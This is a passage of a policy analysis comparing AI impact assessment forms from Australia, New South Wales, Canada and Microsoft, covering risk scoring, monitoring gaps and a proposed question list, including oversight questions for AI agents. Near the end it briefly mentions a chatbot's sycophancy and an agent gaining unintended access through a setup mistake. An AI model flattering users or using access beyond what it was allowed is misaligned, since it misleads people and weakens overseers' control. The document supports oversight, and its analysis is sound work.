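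Monitoring plans are also easier to make comparable than rights assessments. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the rights assessment is a minimum standard, so national authorities may demand more of public bodies, whereas the provider's duties are the same across the EU. Councils in different countries could therefore still produce different assessments, even with a common questionnaire.

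The template's timing may matter as much as its legal status. If the Commission meets its deadline, providers will see the template three months before the duties begin for hiring software. A firm that launches a new program in December 2027 will probably have to design its logs and agree with employers on what data they will send back well before then, so it may have to choose what to monitor before it sees the template.

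## Two Australian governments that shortened their assessment forms

Before Australia's federal government made AI assessments mandatory, staff at 21 volunteer agencies tried a draft assessment form from September to November 2024. The form came from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the federal policy on AI use. The state of New South Wales (NSW) made a bigger change around the end of 2025, when it replaced the first stage of its own form with 16 questions and a set of rules for determining the risk level.

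### The federal pilot

The draft had eleven sections, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. The first three were a screening stage, in which an assessing officer described the purpose and expected benefits of the AI and rated its main risks. If every risk was low, a senior executive could approve the use at that point. If any risk was medium or high, the officer had to do a full assessment by completing the other eight sections, which covered subjects such as fairness, privacy and reliability.

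Agencies reported 43 assessments. Of these, 22 ended at the screening stage and 14 went further, while agencies didn't specify the type of the other seven. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports the results of 23 surveys from 16 agencies:

| Survey result | Share | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the document within five working days | 87% | 20 of 23 |
| Found the questions clear or very clear | 70% | 16 of 23 |
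| Found risks that existing processes would have missed | 65% | 15 of 23 |
| Named the risk rating as difficult | 43% | 10 of 23 |
| Changed the project because of the assessment | 41% | 9 of 22 |

(The DTA also gives 68% for the third result, apparently because one of its tables leaves out a response.)

The 65% is encouraging, but it comes from the assessors' own opinions. The DTA studied how people filled in the form but not what they wrote, so nobody checked whether the new risks were important or which risks the assessors still missed. The nine changed projects may be better evidence, since changing a project takes some work.

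Only two of the 43 uses received a high-risk rating, and the DTA concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence for central oversight of such uses. But the DTA suggested that officers who knew little about AI risks might have rated some uses too low. Participants said assessing officers "don't know what they don't know". If underrating was common, the small number of high-risk ratings would be a reason for more oversight.

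### What "within five days" measured

None of the 14 extended assessments was complete by the end of the pilot. Of the 23 surveys, ten came from extended assessments and 13 from screening alone. Even if all 13 screenings took five days or less, at least seven of the 20 surveys that reported five days or less must have come from unfinished extended assessments. The 87% figure is therefore a poor guide to how long the whole form takes.

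It also measures elapsed days rather than staff time. About half of the assessments involved one to four people, but about a fifth involved ten or more, so three days could mean three days of work for one person or thirty for a team of ten. In the slowest case, more than 20 officials contributed, including privacy, legal, fraud and cyber security staff, and the document took over 20 working days. In about half of the surveys, respondents gave no duration for the overall process, which includes approvals. In 22%, they put it at 11 to 20 days.

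The pilot was short, with few participants and few extended assessments, and five of the 21 agencies returned no survey. Participants disagreed about parts of the form, and most tested simple, early-stage uses that involved no sensitive data. The DTA acknowledges most of these limits. The pilot is fairly good evidence that staff can screen a simple use in a few days, but it provides little evidence about full assessments of risky uses.

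### Rating risk before or after controls

The risk rating drew more complaints than any other part of the form. Officers had to rate each risk "accounting for any risk mitigations and treatments", so each rating combined an estimate of how dangerous the use was with an estimate of how well the planned controls would work.

Suppose two officers assess the benefits chatbot from the worked example, and both expect wrong advice in 1% of conversations. The first trusts caseworkers to call people back in time, rates the risk low, and finishes after three sections. The second doubts that caseworkers will call in time, rates the risk medium, and has to complete eleven. The officers disagree only about the callbacks, but a reviewer comparing their ratings would think they disagree about the chatbot.

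This way of rating also weakened monitoring. The draft's question about a monitoring plan, which appears in the Digital Transformation Agency's *5. Reliability and safety*, was in the part of the form that low-risk uses skipped. An officer who trusted a planned control could rate the risk low and never have to say how the agency would check that control.

Rating risk before controls avoids this, but it sends more uses to a full assessment, including some that ordinary safeguards handle well. The reviewer also needs a residual risk rating. It makes sense to record both, starting with the risk before controls, because the difference shows how much the approval depends on the controls. If the risk of wrong advice falls from high to low because of the callbacks, the callbacks should be one of the first things on the monitoring list.

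The DTA adopted this order in the revised tool it published on 1 December 2025. Another federal form also requires staff to rate risks before mitigation, as the Department of Finance explains in *Completing the Risk Potential Assessment Tool*.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) calls the risk before controls "inherent risk". Officers rating it ignore new controls but count existing standard ones, which leaves some room to argue about what is standard. An agency that already runs a call centre could describe the callbacks as standard and rate the chatbot low again.

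Two other rules make the screening more cautious. Officers who are unsure must choose the higher rating, and the overall rating is the highest given in any of eight risk categories, which include discrimination, privacy, security and access to services. If each category had an independent 10% chance of a medium or high rating, 57% of uses would need a full assessment (1 − 0.9^8). The real share would probably be lower, because a use that is risky in one category is often risky in others.

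The DTA now also describes five levels of consequence for each category. These descriptions should make ratings more consistent. But they use words such as "noticeable" and "significant" instead of numbers, so two officers could still reasonably disagree about whether giving 200 people wrong advice is a minor or moderate harm.

### An open-ended legal review and an untested reassessment

None of the extended assessments got through legal review. The Digital Transformation Agency's *11. Internal review and next steps* gives examples of relevant laws "without limiting the scope of legal review", but agencies' lawyers wanted to know more precisely what they were approving. Legal teams usually need at least several weeks, and some agencies would have had to pay for outside advice. The pilot lasted only three months, which left little time to resolve these problems.

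The revised tool has narrower questions. Officers identify the agency-specific laws and binding policies that affect the use, and record whether the agency has sought legal advice and on what subject. A lawyer can answer "Does the law require a person to make this decision?" much faster than "Is this system legal?"

Under the new questions, it appears to be mostly up to the officer when to involve a lawyer. The DTA advises doing so early if there is any uncertainty. This will save time on straightforward uses, but an officer who has overlooked a legal problem won't feel uncertain about it. It would help to add a few yes-or-no questions where a yes always sends the use to a lawyer. One could be whether the AI automates a decision under an Act, since the DTA already advises agencies to get legal advice in that case.

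The pilot didn't test reassessment. Officers were supposed to reassess a use after a major change, for example when it moved from one stage of development to the next, but no use changed enough during the three months. So the DTA couldn't learn whether officers would notice such a change or how long an update would take. The DTA could easily have simulated a change by telling five agencies that their supplier had replaced the underlying model, then looking at which answers they revised.

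### Monitoring in the revised federal tool

The full revised tool isn't much shorter. It has twelve sections, one more than the draft, and 48 pages of guidance. Assessments of low-risk uses end after section 4, so the form is still short for those uses.

The monitoring questions are more useful than before. In the draft, officers only had to say whether they had a plan to monitor performance and explain it. The new guidance covers almost everything that a monitoring item needs, though in different places:

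| Part of a monitoring item | Where the guidance covers it | Possible answer for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and control | Risk summary (12.3) | Eligible people don't apply; caseworkers call back |
| Indicator and alarm threshold | Acceptance criteria for testing (6.4) | 7 or more errors in 300 conversations |
| Frequency | Monitoring (6.6) | Weekly |
| Owner | Additional roles (1.3) | Head of the enquiries team |
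| Response | Preparedness to intervene (6.7) | Switch off eligibility answers |
| Reassessment trigger | Review log (1.11) | New model version or new group of users |

The acceptance criteria are the most valuable addition. The DTA wants them to be "specific, objective and verifiable" and to describe when a potential harm is adequately controlled. It then asks officers to explain how they will monitor any measurable criteria after launch. This gives the operator a limit to check, which the US government's memo does not provide. However, officers only have to "consider" setting such criteria, and they don't have to name the person who monitors performance.

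An officer who answered every question carefully would have all the parts of a monitoring item, but the operator would need to collect them from six places. The risk summary near the end already lists each medium or high risk with its controls and residual risk, so the Digital Transformation Agency could bring the parts together there by adding columns for the indicator, the threshold and the owner. In the tool's introduction, the agency instead leaves ongoing monitoring measures to a separate risk management plan, which the tool "does not replace", so the operator has no list of monitoring items if nobody writes that plan.

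Low-risk uses need "appropriate plans for monitoring, evaluation and re-validation", but officers who stop after section 4 never reach the monitoring questions in section 6. One extra line in section 4 would fix this: what will you check, how often, and who will do it?

The policy behind the tool has firmer rules on review. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, agencies must regularly monitor every use the policy covers and update the assessment after a material change. They should also watch for changes suppliers make, and could require suppliers by contract to report updates. High-risk uses need a review at least every 12 months, with a report to a board or senior executive on whether the system works as intended and whether the agency is managing the risks effectively.

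Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start meeting the assessment requirement, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses. Agencies therefore have little experience yet of how the yearly reviews or the updates work in practice.

### How New South Wales works out a risk level

NSW has required agencies to assess AI since March 2022, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024). The original form, the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework*, had 25 questions and more than 40 risks to rate. As in the federal draft, officers rated most of these risks after taking controls into account.

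In the redesign, officers no longer choose the risk rating. They answer 16 questions about the use, and an Excel workbook calculates the rating and lists the safeguards the agency must put in place. Digital NSW, the state government's technology arm, and CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* both give the number of questions as 16. Data61, the data science arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped develop and test the scoring.

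The rules consider two kinds of risk. CSIRO calls a risk "intrinsic" if it would still exist with a person or ordinary software doing the same job. Intrinsic risk depends on the purpose, on whether the harm could be reversed, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Design risk comes from choices about how to build and run the system, such as how sensitive its data are, whether a person can override it, and whether people can get a mistake corrected. An agency can reduce design risk by changing the system, but it can avoid an intrinsic risk only by not doing the job.

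The workbook's logic has four layers:

1. The first looks for high intrinsic risk. NSW also has a list of 32 critical uses, such as health diagnosis.
2. The second looks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a system that gives people no way to correct a mistake.
3. The third is a safety net for high risks that the first two may have missed.
4. The fourth adds up a score and compares it with the earlier results. A mismatch marks an unusual case.

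An invented scale shows why a score alone isn't enough. Suppose each of the seven design risks gets 0 to 3 points, and a total of 12 or more counts as high. A system with very sensitive data (3) and no way to correct mistakes (3), but no other problems, scores only 6, so only the rule about combinations would flag it. A system with 2 points on every design risk has no dangerous combination, but its total of 14 is high.

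Fixed rules make the result more consistent, because two officers who give the same answers get the same risk level. Agencies also can't persuade themselves to choose a lower rating, as US agencies can. But officers can still get the answers wrong. If an officer doesn't realise that people will tell a chatbot about their health, the workbook will treat the data as less sensitive than it is. A reviewer can check such a factual answer against a few real conversations, though, which is easier than checking a rating of "medium".

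Digital NSW describes the result as the risk before mitigation. This is only partly true, because a human override and a way to correct mistakes count as design choices even though they are controls. If an answer about such a choice lowers the risk level, operators should treat it as an assumption and monitor whether it holds.

### One low-risk use and one public chatbot

The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives a public chatbot as an example of a high-risk use. The table compares it with an invented low-risk use, a tool that summarises published reports for policy staff. The answers are illustrative, but the summarising tool would probably get a low rating under the rules.

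| | Summaries of published reports | Chatbot that helps people apply for services |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Policy staff | Anyone who needs a service, including vulnerable people |
| Possible harm | Staff repeat a mistake, which they can correct | People get wrong advice and may miss out on a service |
| Data | Public documents | Possibly sensitive personal information |
| Risk level | Low | High |
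| What the agency must do | Follow the listed rules and policies, sign off and save the file | Privacy assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and accessibility requirements |
| Outside review | None | AI Review Committee |

NSW's 2022 form listed a "public facing chatbot" as an example of midrange risk. The higher rating seems right for a chatbot that gives advice on services, since the benefits chatbot could cost people money without anyone noticing. But iTnews wrote in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* that it understood agencies don't have to reassess existing systems unless these have changed greatly. A chatbot from 2023 could therefore keep its midrange rating while an identical new one goes to the committee.

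The committee's role has changed too. Under the 2022 form, a project went to the committee if its risk was midrange or higher after controls. The Australian Government Architecture, a federal collection of digital guidance, apparently describes a later version in which a project went to the committee only if its risk was still high after controls. A risky project with convincing plans could therefore avoid outside review. In the redesign, a public chatbot goes to the committee because of what it does, however good the agency's plans are.

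### "From days to less than 30 minutes"

The NSW Government says that the redesign cuts assessment time "from days to less than 30 minutes". iTnews attributes the claim to the Office for AI, which developed the framework. Daniel Ward, an adviser in that office, told Digital NSW that the new assessment takes 15 minutes and that the old one took "upwards of 40 hours". Neither account explains how the office measured these times or how many assessments it timed.

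The comparison is also uneven because the 15 minutes cover only the first 16 questions, while the 40 hours cover a whole assessment with expert input. This hardly matters for the summary tool, since the 16 questions are almost all it needs, but for the chatbot they only produce a list of further work. If a legal review takes several weeks, as it usually did in the federal agencies, cutting the first step to 15 minutes won't get the chatbot approved much sooner.

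Most of the saving comes from low-risk uses. Suppose an agency has 20 uses of AI, 16 of them low-risk. At 40 hours each, the old form would take 800 hours. The new form takes 15 minutes to screen each use, or 5 hours for all 20. If the four riskier uses still need 40 hours each, the total is 165 hours, which is 79% less. The saving is 99% only for the low-risk uses, which need nothing beyond the screening.

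The redesigned framework also contains more questions than the old one. Staff first answer 16 questions, and the workbook then selects those that seem relevant from another 349 "focus questions". Staff save time because they don't have to answer everything, so the benefit depends on whether the first 16 questions lead to the right focus questions.

Wrongly rating a use as low-risk also saves time, so the hours saved can't show whether the screening works. CSIRO reports that the team tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases, including 20 reference cases with a known risk level. These came from real NSW projects, examples in the EU's AI Act and documented incidents. According to CSIRO, the framework consistently identified high-risk cases and gave the expected results.

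CSIRO doesn't give an error rate, however, and only the 20 reference cases could show whether a rating was correct. If seven of them were high-risk and the framework identified all seven, it could still miss up to 35% of high-risk uses (at 95% confidence, if the seven were a random sample). The other 2,400 or so cases can help find odd results and disagreements between layers, but they can't reveal a risk that every layer misses. Data61 also helped develop the logic it was testing, so the test wasn't independent.

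An independent check of the workbook's low ratings would be within a state government's budget. Experts could fully assess 50 uses that the workbook rated low, without being told the rating. At 40 hours each, that would take 2,000 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. If they found no high-risk uses among the 50, the true share of high-risk uses among all those rated low would probably be below 6%.

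*NSW govt to refresh AI framework* (Brookes) reported that the AI Review Committee passed a dozen projects in its first year, and that every one of them needed changes first. These were high-value or high-risk projects under an earlier version of the framework, so the result can't be applied to low-rated uses today. But it does suggest that experts would often find problems in agencies' own assessments.

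### What the operators receive

NSW's old form was slow, but it gave the people running a system more guidance on monitoring its performance. If a live system had no performance measures and targets, the team had to pause development until it did. The form also required a named officer to be responsible for technical performance, separate from the one responsible for the project's outcomes. For systems that keep learning from new data, it recommended weekly checks at moderate risk and monthly checks at low risk.

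*New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, published on Apolitical, a website for public servants, says the new workbook produces a risk level, a list of mandatory safeguards, a record of who signed off and, if the agency answers the focus questions, a risk register. The description doesn't mention indicators, alarm thresholds or monitoring frequencies. NSW recommends the focus questions but doesn't require them, so an agency could finish the mandatory parts of the workbook without adding anything to the register.

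| | Federal tool (2025) | NSW form (2022) | NSW redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to check | Acceptance criteria, if the officer sets any | Performance measures and targets | Risks in the register, if the agency answers the focus questions |
| How often | The agency proposes an interval | Weekly or monthly for systems that keep learning, a custom schedule at high risk | No interval in the published descriptions |
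| When to reassess | After a material change, with a yearly review at high risk | Periodically, with regular external audits at high risk | When the features, data, purpose or decision context change |

None of the three gives the operator a finished list of monitoring items. The federal tool comes closest if the officer completes the full assessment and follows the optional advice.

NSW requires agencies to repeat the assessment after certain changes, but this can't replace monitoring. Suppose the supplier updates the chatbot's model and wrong advice rises from 1% to 3%. The workbook rates the kind of use, not how well the system is working. The chatbot still has the same purpose, users and data, so the officer would probably give the same 16 answers and get the same risk level.

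The redesigned workbook already turns answers into a list of safeguards, and it could produce a draft monitoring list in the same way. If an officer answers that the public will rely on the AI's advice, the workbook could add a line for "share of wrong answers in a random sample", with blanks for the limit, the frequency and the owner. Ward says the framework is machine-readable and his office plans to move it out of Excel. That move would be a good time to add the monitoring list.

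## Which questions a risk assessment should ask

A form can produce a monitoring list only if its questions identify things people can check. The Canadian government and Microsoft have also published their questions in full. The Canadian government turns the answers into a score, while Microsoft has reviewers judge them.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any automated system that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit, affects that person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments fill in the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match what they built. They then publish the result.

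The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. An earlier version had 85 questions in total.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk areas | 65 | 169 |
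| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation areas | 41 | 77 |

The department adds up the risk points and takes 15% off the total if it has at least 80% of the mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. The Government of Canada used an older version of the questionnaire to assess an AI assistant for pay cases, and the deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46, which was Level II. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise claims show a score of 30, no deduction and Level I.

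The level determines many of the department's duties under a separate directive, which the Government of Canada amended in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table follows a proposal from seven months earlier, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the final wording may differ.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
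|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A person | A person |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Explanation | A general one, published | Also individual reasons for each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
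| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Who approves launch | The senior official in charge of the programme | The senior official in charge of the programme | The head of the department | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The main differences between levels are probably stable. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and it had the same approval rules for those levels. A peer review guide from the Government of Canada (2025) gives the same numbers of experts.

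Adding up points makes systems easy to compare, but it can hide a severe harm. The impact and decision areas account for 60 of the 169 points. A system with the worst score in both, and no points elsewhere, would get 36%, which is Level II, where the system may make final decisions by itself. A real system would get some points in other areas, but it would need about 25 of them to reach Level III. The New South Wales workbook reduces this problem with separate rules for high intrinsic risk and dangerous combinations.

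The deduction can also remove an important control. A system with a risk score of 90 (53%) is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. It stays at that level with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score drops to 45% and the requirement no longer applies. The department could have earned nearly all those points for good records, data quality and privacy protection, none of which helps much if the system wrongly refuses someone a benefit.

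Some systems may not need the form. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites but includes one that officers use to recommend a course of action. The invented benefits chatbot falls between the two, so an agency could argue that the chatbot is exempt, much as it could under the US memo.

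### Microsoft's template

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) has 27 numbered items and no score. Microsoft says its internal rules require an assessment for every AI system, usually when the team is defining the product's vision and requirements.

| Section | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| System information | Description, purpose, features, regions and languages, ways of deploying it, intended uses |
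| Each intended use | Whether the system solves the problem, who could benefit or suffer, who oversees it, which groups need attention for fairness, how mature the technology is, how complex the task and setting are, what role people play |
| Adverse impact | Restricted and unsupported uses, known limitations, effects of failure and misuse, and whether the system could affect life opportunities, safety or human rights |
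| Data | What data the system needs and whether existing data are suitable |
| Summary | All the harms in one table with ideas for mitigation, a check against 17 company goals, and sign-off |

The team repeats the eight items in the second section for each intended use, so a system with three uses has 43 items. This takes time but separates risks that a single answer would mix together. For example, the benefits chatbot explains the rules and tells people whether they qualify. A vague explanation may only annoy someone, but a wrong answer about whether they qualify can cost them money, so that use needs stronger controls.

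In the summary table, the team lists each harm and its first ideas for reducing it, but not how to notice the harm after launch. Ongoing monitoring is one of the 17 goals and applies to every system, so Microsoft handles it outside the template. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

### Where the lists agree

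The table compares these two forms with the US and EU assessments. "Elsewhere" means the organisation covers the subject in a rule or instruction outside the questions.

| Question | US | EU | Canada | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whom could it harm, and how? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who oversees it? | Elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the data suit the purpose? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
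| When will someone reassess it? | Yes | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
| How does it compare with the existing process? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| How could people misuse it? | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| For how long and how often will it run? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can people reverse its effects? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Could it damage the environment? | No | No | Yes | No |
| How mature is the technology? | No | No | No | Yes |
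| What measurement would reveal the harm? | No | No | No | No |

A question that appears in only one of these lists can still be important. Whether people can reverse a system's effects is a good guide to how much protection it needs, and New South Wales also uses this question. The last row is the biggest gap, and Australia's federal form comes closest to filling it because it invites officers to set measurable acceptance criteria.

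### A test for keeping a question

A question is worth including if at least one plausible answer would change the deployment decision or lead the team to add a control or monitoring item. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a different form from the 2022 one, is similarly meant to help teams produce "backlog items", or entries in a development team's list of work.

The next table applies the test to one question from Microsoft's 2022 template and four from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The questions are shortened.

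| Question | Answer that would change something | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses did the team not design or evaluate the system for? (Microsoft) | "Advice on appeals": block such requests or count them | Keep |
| Is there a non-automated alternative if the system is down for a long time? (Canada) | "No": set one up before launch | Keep |
| Are there monitoring processes to detect changes in performance? (Canada) | "No": create one | Keep, but reword |
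| Is the model discriminative or generative? (Canada) | None | Drop |
| What positive impacts should the system have? (Canada) | None that a team is likely to give | Drop |

The monitoring question passes only because the reviewer learns something from a "no". A department that answers "yes" doesn't have to name an indicator or a threshold, so the reviewer learns as little from that answer as from the status field in the US inventory. It would be better to ask "What will you measure, and what result would make you act?", because any honest answer is useful.

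The question about the type of model doesn't help a reviewer decide what to check, because it's about statistical theory. A discriminative model learns only to tell categories apart, while a generative model learns what the data in each category look like. Canada's examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, two old methods for sorting data into categories. A simple spam filter and a modern chatbot could therefore both count as generative. A better question is "Does the system write text that people will rely on?", because if the answer is yes, someone should check samples for false statements.

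The question about positive impacts also fails, because a team that wants to launch a system will always describe some benefit. Canada also asks how the department expects the system to change its performance against existing targets, which is a better question. If decisions take 30 days now and the department expects 10, the operator can check the average after three months. If it's still 28 days, the system hasn't delivered the benefit that justified the risk, and the reviewer may want to reconsider the approval.

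Scoring complicates the test a little. Any question that carries points could push a Canadian system into a higher level and so add controls, depending on how close the system already is to the boundary. The same answer could add controls to one system but not to an equally dangerous one, so the chance of raising the level is a weak reason to keep a question. Some items that fail the test are still needed for the record, such as the project's name and the author's job title. They can go in a header that the reviewer doesn't need to study.

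### Twelve questions that pass

The list below draws on all the cases. The last column shows how the benefits agency might answer.

| Question | What the answer yields | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the system for, and which uses do we exclude? | A limit on use, and a count of requests outside it | It explains benefits but may not tell anyone that they don't qualify |
| 2. Whom could it affect, including people who never use it? | Groups to check separately | People with weak English, and children in a claimant's household |
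| 3. What is the worst harm it could plausibly cause? | The decision to deploy, and usually the first monitoring item | An eligible person goes without money for years |
| 4. How could people misuse it, deliberately or by accident? | A filter or warning, and a count of attempts | Someone asks how to hide income |
| 5. What did testing find, and how closely did the tests resemble real use? | A baseline and an alarm threshold | 10 errors in 1,000 conversations |
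| 6. What are we assuming will stay true? | A check on each assumption | The reference text matches the law |
| 7. Which controls do we rely on, and how could each one fail? | A check on each control | Caseworkers call back too late |
| 8. What can the system do without a person's approval? | A permission limit or an approval step | It can send a form but not submit one |
| 9. What could a supplier change without telling us? | A contract term, and a regular test for changes | The provider replaces the model |
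| 10. How would we notice the harm? | An indicator or, if there is none, a restriction or audit | A weekly sample, and follow-up calls |
| 11. Who can stop the system, and how quickly? | A named owner and an agreed response | The head of enquiries, within one working day |
| 12. What would reopen this assessment? | Reassessment triggers | A new model, benefit or language |

Several of these questions might have helped in the real cases. Question 5 could have led a hospital to test the Epic Sepsis Model on its own patients before relying on the supplier's figures. Answering question 10 would have shown OpenAI that it had no measure of sycophancy. Question 7 might have prompted Anthropic to ask whether its filters could be switched off somewhere without anyone noticing. But it's easy to write questions that fit known failures, and nobody has tested whether this list would help identify new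 ones.

The word "plausibly" in question 3 needs a clear test, because otherwise the answer can depend on how worried or optimistic the assessor is. A useful rule is to count a harm as plausible only if the assessor can describe it step by step, starting from something the system could really do. The benefits agency can do this easily: the chatbot gives a wrong verdict, the person believes it, and nobody else tells them about the benefit.

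For question 12, the Government of Canada's scope guide offers a practical starting list. It calls for a new assessment when a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different population or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and retraining that doesn't significantly change how the system works don't require one. It is hard to tell, however, whether retraining has changed how the system works. The benefits agency's 200 fixed questions would help show this, so questions 9 and 12 should share a monitoring item.

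### Whether to use the system at all

A school could install cameras that alert teachers when pupils look bored. Even if the system worked as intended and staff checked its accuracy every week, the school might still decide that it shouldn't watch children in this way. Questions about legitimacy don't yield an indicator to track, so a team looking for things to monitor could easily leave them out.

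A risk assessment should ask questions whose answers can change the decision to deploy. Canada asks departments three good questions of this kind: whether they considered non-automated processes, what would happen if they didn't deploy the system, and whether they need new policy or legal authority. But no score rules a system out, since even a Level IV system can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it.

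A short form should therefore add a question before the other twelve: "Are we entitled to do this, and could we do it without AI?" The form should also name someone who can refuse the project based on the answer. This question is most useful early, before a team has spent a year on the system and has a strong reason to defend it. Canada requires departments to consult their lawyers at the concept stage for a similar reason.

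### Harms that nobody has listed

Even a well-chosen fixed set of questions will miss some harms. One remedy is to end with an open question, such as "What could go wrong that we haven't asked about?" An assessor in a hurry may write "nothing", so more than one person should answer it separately. If each person would notice 60% of the serious harms, two people would together notice 84% (1 − 0.4²), provided their blind spots were unrelated. Colleagues on the same project probably have similar blind spots, so the second person should come from outside the team.

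Microsoft's template makes the open question "What could go wrong?" easier to answer. It has a table with ten blank rows for people with a stake in the system, and the team writes down possible harms for each. The team is likely to give a more useful answer if it considers a specific person, such as someone applying on behalf of a parent with dementia.

People a system may harm often know more about that harm than the assessor does. Canada asks departments whether they consulted the clients the system will affect most and, if not, why not, but consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department could score nothing for it and still qualify for the deduction, because it needs only 62 points and the other areas offer 67.

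Consultation also works better with a specific question. The benefits agency could ask claimants and welfare advisers, "If the chatbot got this wrong, how would you find out, and who would you tell?" An adviser might reply that people usually learn about a missed benefit months later, from a neighbour. The agency would then know to keep its conversation records for longer than a few weeks.

Complaints can reveal harms that both the assessor and the people consulted missed. A 2024 Government of Canada proposal would have departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where a person overrides the system, then use these records to correct problems. Overrides are especially useful because they record errors that officials notice in their normal work. The benefits chatbot would produce no overrides, because no official takes part in its conversations. Someone could read all the complaints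 and reports of unexpected impacts every month and reopen the assessment if one describes a harm that isn't on the list.

### When the assessor doesn't know the answer

Assessors may overlook risks they know nothing about, as participants in the Australian pilot warned. A form's rules can also hide the gaps in knowledge that assessors recognise. For example, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer.

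Giving unanswered questions no points is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions, it means a department can face fewer duties because it knows less about its system. Suppose a system's true risk score is 95 (56%, Level III), but the team can't answer questions that account for 15 of those points. The score falls to 80 (47%, Level II), so a person no longer has to make the final decision. Some of Canada's questions reduce this problem by offering "unsure" as an answer and asking the department to explain.

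Australia's federal rule tells officers who are unsure to choose the higher rating. This is safer, but it can also send harmless systems to a full assessment, so each "don't know" should have a person responsible for finding the answer and a deadline. If nobody at the benefits agency knows how well the chatbot works in Arabic, the agency could give someone two weeks to test it and, as a control, switch Arabic off until then.

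### Extra questions for AI agents

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its chatbot with an AI agent that can also update addresses, submit applications and withdraw claims. Neither form has questions written for such a system. Microsoft's template dates from June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Canada's 2025 questions mainly concern systems that make or support a decision. Some of their questions need only small changes to work for agents.

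Canada asks whether there is a process to grant, monitor and revoke people's access to the system. For an agent, the agency also needs to ask what the system itself can access. The answer should be a list of accounts, tools and data, and someone should check it against what the agent can actually access. A setup mistake like the one in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests can give an agent access that nobody intended. The benefits agency could run a nightly script that uses the agent's account to attempt a few forbidden actions on dummy records. If any succeeds, the owner suspends the agent.

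Canada's question about whether the effects of a decision are reversible is also useful, but a single answer isn't enough for an agent that can do many different things. The agency needs an answer for each kind of action:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Send a link to a form | There is nothing to undo | The agent acts alone |
| Change an address | Mostly, though a letter may already have gone to the wrong place | The agent acts, and the claimant gets a message at the old and new addresses |
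| Withdraw a claim | Not fully, because the claimant may lose money for past months | The agent waits for a caseworker's approval |

Microsoft's item on the role of people distinguishes systems that go ahead unless a reviewer intervenes from systems that can't proceed until a person approves. The first arrangement may be acceptable for an address change, but it would let an agent permanently withdraw a claim while the reviewer is at lunch.

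The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), gives similar advice in a checklist on human oversight of automated decisions. It recommends more formal, "fail-safe" oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter methods where the risk is lower. Matching oversight to risk also keeps the workload manageable. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of which are withdrawals, and a caseworker needs three minutes to review each action. Reviewing everything would take 50 hours, while reviewing only the withdrawals would take one hour.

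Approval can fail as a control, because a caseworker who sees hundreds of correct requests may stop reading them. EDPS notes that how well oversight works depends heavily on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. The agency could test whether the caseworker is still checking requests by adding ten wrong withdrawals to the queue each month, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the caseworker refuses. If the caseworker approves more than one of the ten, the owner should find out why before the agent handles more withdrawals.

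Canada also asks whether the system will interface with other IT systems. For an agent the answer is almost always yes, so an agency learns little from asking. A better question is "Which other systems can influence what it does, and which ones act on what it does?" Suppose the agent updates an address, a fraud detection system treats the new address as suspicious, and a payment system stops the claimant's money. The claimant then can't pay the rent, even though each system worked as designed. The agency could measure how often payments stop within two weeks of an address change by the agent, and compare that with the rate for changes made by staff.

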